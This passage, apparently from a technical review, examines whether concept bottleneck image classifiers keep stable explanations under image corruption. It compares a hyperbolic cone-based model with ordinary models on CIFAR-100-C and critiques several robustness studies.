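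The new model places images and concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has much more room far from the centre than near it. This suits concepts, because a few general ones branch into many specific ones. "Animal" lies near the centre and "bushy tail" farther out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and the concept is active if the image falls inside this cone or just outside it. With the paper's settings for CIFAR-100, the rule is:

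$$\omega=\arcsin\!\left(\frac{0.253}{r}\right),\qquad a=\max\!\left(0,\ 1.4-\frac{\varphi}{\omega}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the concept's distance from the centre, and $\omega$ is half the opening angle of its cone. $\varphi$ is the angle at the concept between the cone's axis and the image. The concept is active if $a$ is above zero. The factor 1.4 allows the image to be up to 40% beyond the cone's edge. Uyterlinde and colleagues chose this value because it best separated pairs of related words, such as "Persian cat" and "cat", from random pairs.

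The cones differ greatly in width. The table shows two invented concepts, one of them at 0.27, the smallest distance that the paper allows:

| Concept | Distance from centre | Half-angle of cone | Activation, image at 35° | Activation, image at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.27 | 69.6° | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specific | 0.50 | 30.4° | 0.25 | 0 |

If a corruption moves the image from 35° to 45°, the specific concept switches off, but the general one stays on unless the angle exceeds 97°.

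Both models end by computing a weighted sum of the concept activations for each class. To compare the explanations, Uyterlinde and colleagues set the ordinary model's cut-off so that both models had the same number of active concepts on average, because larger sets overlap more by chance.

### How much the active concepts changed

At severity 1, the mildest level, the Jaccard similarity between the ordinary model's clean and corrupted concept sets fell as low as 0.3 under noise. If the two sets are equally large, only 46% of the active concepts remained active. The hyperbolic model's similarity was about 0.3 higher on average across the corruption categories. At severity 5, its average over all fifteen corruption types was still above 0.7, which corresponds to keeping at least 82% of the concepts.

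A similarity of 0.3 is a bad result at severity 1, which leaves nearly all of the original evidence in the picture.

The paper describes the ordinary model's stability as falling rapidly with severity, while the hyperbolic model's stays high. But it also reports a gap of about 0.35 between them at every severity. If the gap is constant, both models lose the same amount of similarity as the corruption gets stronger, so the hyperbolic model has a large advantage from the start but doesn't degrade more slowly.

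The cut-off may explain some of the ordinary model's poor result. Suppose four concepts have cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26, and the cut-off is 0.25. If noise lowers all four by 0.025, only the first two stay active and the Jaccard similarity is 0.5, although the order of the four hasn't changed. Comparing the top four concepts for each image would give a similarity of 1. Uyterlinde and colleagues used a top-concepts rule like this to compare accuracy on clean images, but not in the stability test. A general shift could also push concepts across the hyperbolic rule's cut-off. We can't tell which model this affects more without knowing how close each model's concepts are to its cut-off.

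### Are the concepts specific to the image?

A concept that is active for almost every photograph will stay active under almost any corruption. The hyperbolic model's wide cones make this a serious possibility. Uyterlinde and colleagues note that the most general concepts "activate indiscriminately", so they removed roughly the most general fifth from both models' lists. The broadest remaining concepts still have the 97° limit calculated above.

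The paper does not report how similar the concept sets of *different* clean images are, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could be large enough to remove the advantage. Suppose two unrelated photographs have an average similarity of 0.1 in the ordinary model and 0.6 in the hyperbolic one. The ordinary model's similarity of 0.3 after corruption is then 22% of the way from its average to a perfect match, and the hyperbolic model's 0.7 is 25% of the way. The part of the explanation that is specific to the image would be about equally stable in both models.

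Another experiment in the paper suggests that the effect is smaller than this. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, Uyterlinde and colleagues checked how often a general concept such as "building" was active when a more specific one such as "school" was. With the same factor of 1.4, the general concept was active in 54% of cases for the hyperbolic model and 43% for the ordinary one. If a model's general concepts had been active for nearly every picture, its figure would have been close to 100%. However, SUN397 has a different list of concepts, so the same check on CIFAR-100 could come out differently. Comparing the concept sets of a few thousand pairs of clean test images would answer the question without new training.

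### Do stable concepts go with correct answers?

The hyperbolic model was also more accurate than the ordinary one on 13 of the 15 corruption types. Uyterlinde and colleagues say this confirms a "strong association" between stable concepts and robust predictions.

Two models are too few to show that concept stability is associated with accuracy. Even if stability and accuracy were unrelated, the same model would lead on both about half the time. The fifteen corruption types are not fifteen independent tests, because they all compare the same two models. If the hyperbolic model's concepts were also more stable on the two corruption types where it was not more accurate, those two results count against the association.

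The hyperbolic model was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images, where its best accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary model built on CLIP. The lead was larger when both models could use only 50 concepts: 69.7% against 61.3%. A model that is several points better on clean images will usually be better on corrupted ones too, as with the networks whose low mCE came mostly from general accuracy. The paper gives no accuracy figures that would show whether the hyperbolic model lost fewer points under corruption.

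The two models probably differ in more than their activation rule. In most of the comparisons, the ordinary model uses CLIP and the hyperbolic one uses HyCoCLIP, a vision-language model trained to capture how parts relate to whole scenes. Both were trained on the same 20 million pictures. The paper doesn't name the ordinary model's network for the corruption test, but if it was CLIP, the stability could come from HyCoCLIP's vectors rather than the cones. For clean accuracy and for the pairs of general and specific concepts, Uyterlinde and colleagues also ran the ordinary rule on HyCoCLIP, and the cones still did better. Doing the same on CIFAR-100-C would show whether the stability comes from the vectors or the cones.

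It would also help to compare stability with accuracy as severity rises, but the paper doesn't give the accuracy at each level. It only calls severity 3 the tipping point for accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply there while concept similarity stays above 0.7 up to severity 5, the hyperbolic model must sometimes keep most of its concepts and still get the class wrong. This is possible because the model's last step uses the strength of each activation, which can change a lot while the set of concepts stays the same, as it did for the fox classifier's photograph B.

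The effect of a concept error on the prediction also depends on how the model chooses a class from its concepts, so two models with equally unstable concepts can differ in how often their predictions change. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares two rules for choosing the class when up to half of the concepts contain random errors. One rule uses a weighted sum of the concepts, and the other picks the class whose typical list of concepts is closest to the predicted list. The second rule lost less accuracy, especially with many errors. Suppose "flat tail" has a weight of 3 for "beaver", and "fur" and "whiskers" have a weight of 1 each. Missing the tail removes 60% of the weighted sum, but it is only one mismatch out of three when the model compares lists.

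A more convincing test of the association would check, for each model and severity separately, whether the images whose concepts changed most were also the ones whose predicted class changed.

### Do concept bottlenecks add robustness?

Before the CIFAR-100-C experiment, researchers disagreed about whether a concept layer makes a classifier more or less robust. The earlier studies used deliberate attacks and measured different things.

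In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) made almost invisible changes to images to alter the active concepts as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. On bird images with 112 concepts, this attack reduced the Jaccard similarity to 0.20 in a model that had learned concepts and classes together, and to 0.23 in a sequential model, which learns the concepts first and the classes afterwards. Combining training on attacked images with a change in the order of training raised the similarity to 0.54.

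Sinha and colleagues were already using Jaccard similarity for concept sets, although Uyterlinde and colleagues write that they know of no standard measure of concept stability. Mild random noise brought the ordinary CIFAR-100 model's similarity to 0.3, not far above what a targeted attack achieved on birds. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the number of active concepts may differ.

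Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked the class prediction instead and reported only class accuracy. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that concept models are inherently more robust than standard networks. On bird images, the standard network was more accurate on clean images and under weak attacks. The sequential concept model was more accurate under the stronger attacks, by 10.7 points at one strength. After all the models had trained on attacked images, the standard network led by about 9 points.

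They also give a mathematical argument. A concept model computes $f(x)=h(g(x))$, where $g$ finds the concepts and $h$ picks the class, so its sensitivity to the image is the product of two slopes:

$$\frac{df}{dx}=h'(g(x))\cdot g'(x)$$

Rasheed and colleagues reason that $g$ filters out irrelevant detail, so this product should be smaller than in a standard network. But their standard network has the same two parts and differs only in training, so the same formula applies to it. A concept model with slopes of 0.5 and 4, for example, would be twice as sensitive as a standard network with slopes of 1 and 1, so the formula alone can't show which network is more robust.

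Both studies can be right, because a concept layer might protect the class prediction from some attacks and still let an attacker change the predicted concepts. Sinha and colleagues did not compare their models with a standard network, and Rasheed and colleagues did not measure how much the concepts changed.

### Changing concepts and classes separately

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, tried to settle the disagreement by measuring both. They used generated pictures of birds and everyday objects, not CIFAR-100-C. An image generator starts from a list of random numbers and draws a picture from it, and theirs has a layer of concepts partway through. This let them change a picture in two ways:

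- A *geometric* change adds a little noise to the random numbers, so the whole picture shifts gradually.
- A *semantic* change flips chosen concepts, for example from "present" to "absent", and then draws the picture again.

They recorded how many of the generator's concepts flipped and how often each classifier changed its predicted class. For the concept model, they also measured how far its own concept scores moved. The table gives some of the results for birds, with fifteen concepts and a ResNet-50 as the basis of both classifiers:

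| Change to the picture | Concepts flipped | Movement of the concept model's scores | Class changed, concept model (%) | Class changed, standard network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, weak | 0.79 | 1.59 | 46.6 | 42.2 |
| Semantic | 1 | 1.87 | 45.0 | 42.7 |
| Semantic | 2 | 2.57 | 60.9 | 58.4 |
| Geometric, medium | 2.14 | 3.26 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| Geometric, strong | 4.10 | 4.84 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
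| Semantic | 5 | 3.61 | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Semantic | 10 | 4.46 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

The number of flipped concepts poorly predicts how often the class changes. Flipping about two concepts changed the concept model's answer for 61% of pictures in one case and 77% in the other, and a strong geometric change that flipped four concepts changed the class more often than flipping ten directly. The amount the model's scores moved was a better predictor. Ranking the study's nine conditions by this amount gave the same order as ranking them by rate of class change, except for one neighbouring pair.

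Neither the number of flipped concepts nor the size of the change in concept scores reliably predicts, across tasks, how often the predicted class changes. On the object pictures, the strongest geometric change flipped 8.4 of 18 concepts on average, but the predicted class changed for only 0.02% of pictures. The concept scores moved by 1.93, about as much as they did on birds when 45% of the predictions changed. The ten object classes are easy to tell apart, so a large change in the concepts still leaves the picture closest to the right class. The 200 bird species are much more alike, so a similar change alters the prediction more often. CIFAR-100 has both similar and distinct classes, and unstable concepts are probably more likely to change predictions for its five kinds of tree than for its streetcars.

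Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about corruption. Zhang and colleagues counted flipped concepts in the generator, not the classifier, so the count doesn't measure explanation stability. Changing a concept, such as wing colour, may also turn the picture into one of a different bird, so a new answer may be correct, whereas fog or noise in CIFAR-100-C leaves the true class the same.

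The study found little difference between the two classifiers on the point originally in dispute. The concept model changed its answer slightly more often than the standard network in all nine bird conditions, but only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The concept model was more robust than the standard network when an attacker changed the generator's random numbers, but less robust when the attacker changed the concepts.

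Zhang and colleagues suggest that concept layers are most useful when the classes are similar, but their results are inconsistent. They added ten similar classes to the object task and applied a medium geometric change. With a ResNet-50, the concept model changed its answer for fewer pictures than the standard network did (6.1% against 8.0%), but with a DenseNet-161 it changed its answer for more (10.0% against 6.7%). The concept model had no advantage on birds, where many of the classes are very similar.

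### Accuracy on ordinary corruptions

None of these attack studies used the benchmark's corruptions, but *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) used CIFAR-10-C, which has the same corruptions. Its model first picks out concepts that seem to fit the picture, then finds and cuts out the region that shows each one. It then scores the concepts in each region and adds up the evidence for each class, giving some regions more weight than others. A user can therefore see which concepts and which parts of the picture supported the answer.

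They compared it with two concept models that score the picture as a whole. The averages below follow from their error rates for each type of corruption, averaged over the five severities:

| Model | All fifteen types (%) | Without the noises (%) | Brightness (%) | Pixelation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-based model | 35.8 | 32.7 | 24.0 | 48.4 |
| Label-free concept model | 39.3 | 34.6 | 17.4 | 40.7 |
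| Post-hoc concept model | 53.9 | 49.0 | 32.1 | 56.2 |

The region-based model had the lowest average error, but more than half of its lead over the label-free model came from the three noise corruptions. It did worse than the label-free model on snow, brightness and pixelation. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore treat the results as supplementary and do not claim that the model is robust in general.

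All three models did badly compared with AugMix networks, which average about 11% error on the benchmark. The concept models' underlying networks and training differ too much to conclude that the concept layer caused the errors, but the results do show that a concept layer by itself can't replace training that makes a network robust to corruption.

Eisenberg and colleagues did not measure whether the regions or concepts stayed the same under corruption. Their model cuts out regions before it scores concepts, so noise or blur can change an explanation by changing the regions as well as the concept scores. LIME had the same problem with its patches on ImageNet-C. A stability test would need to compare both regions and concepts, because the "tail" concept could remain active while the region that supports it moves from the animal to a branch.
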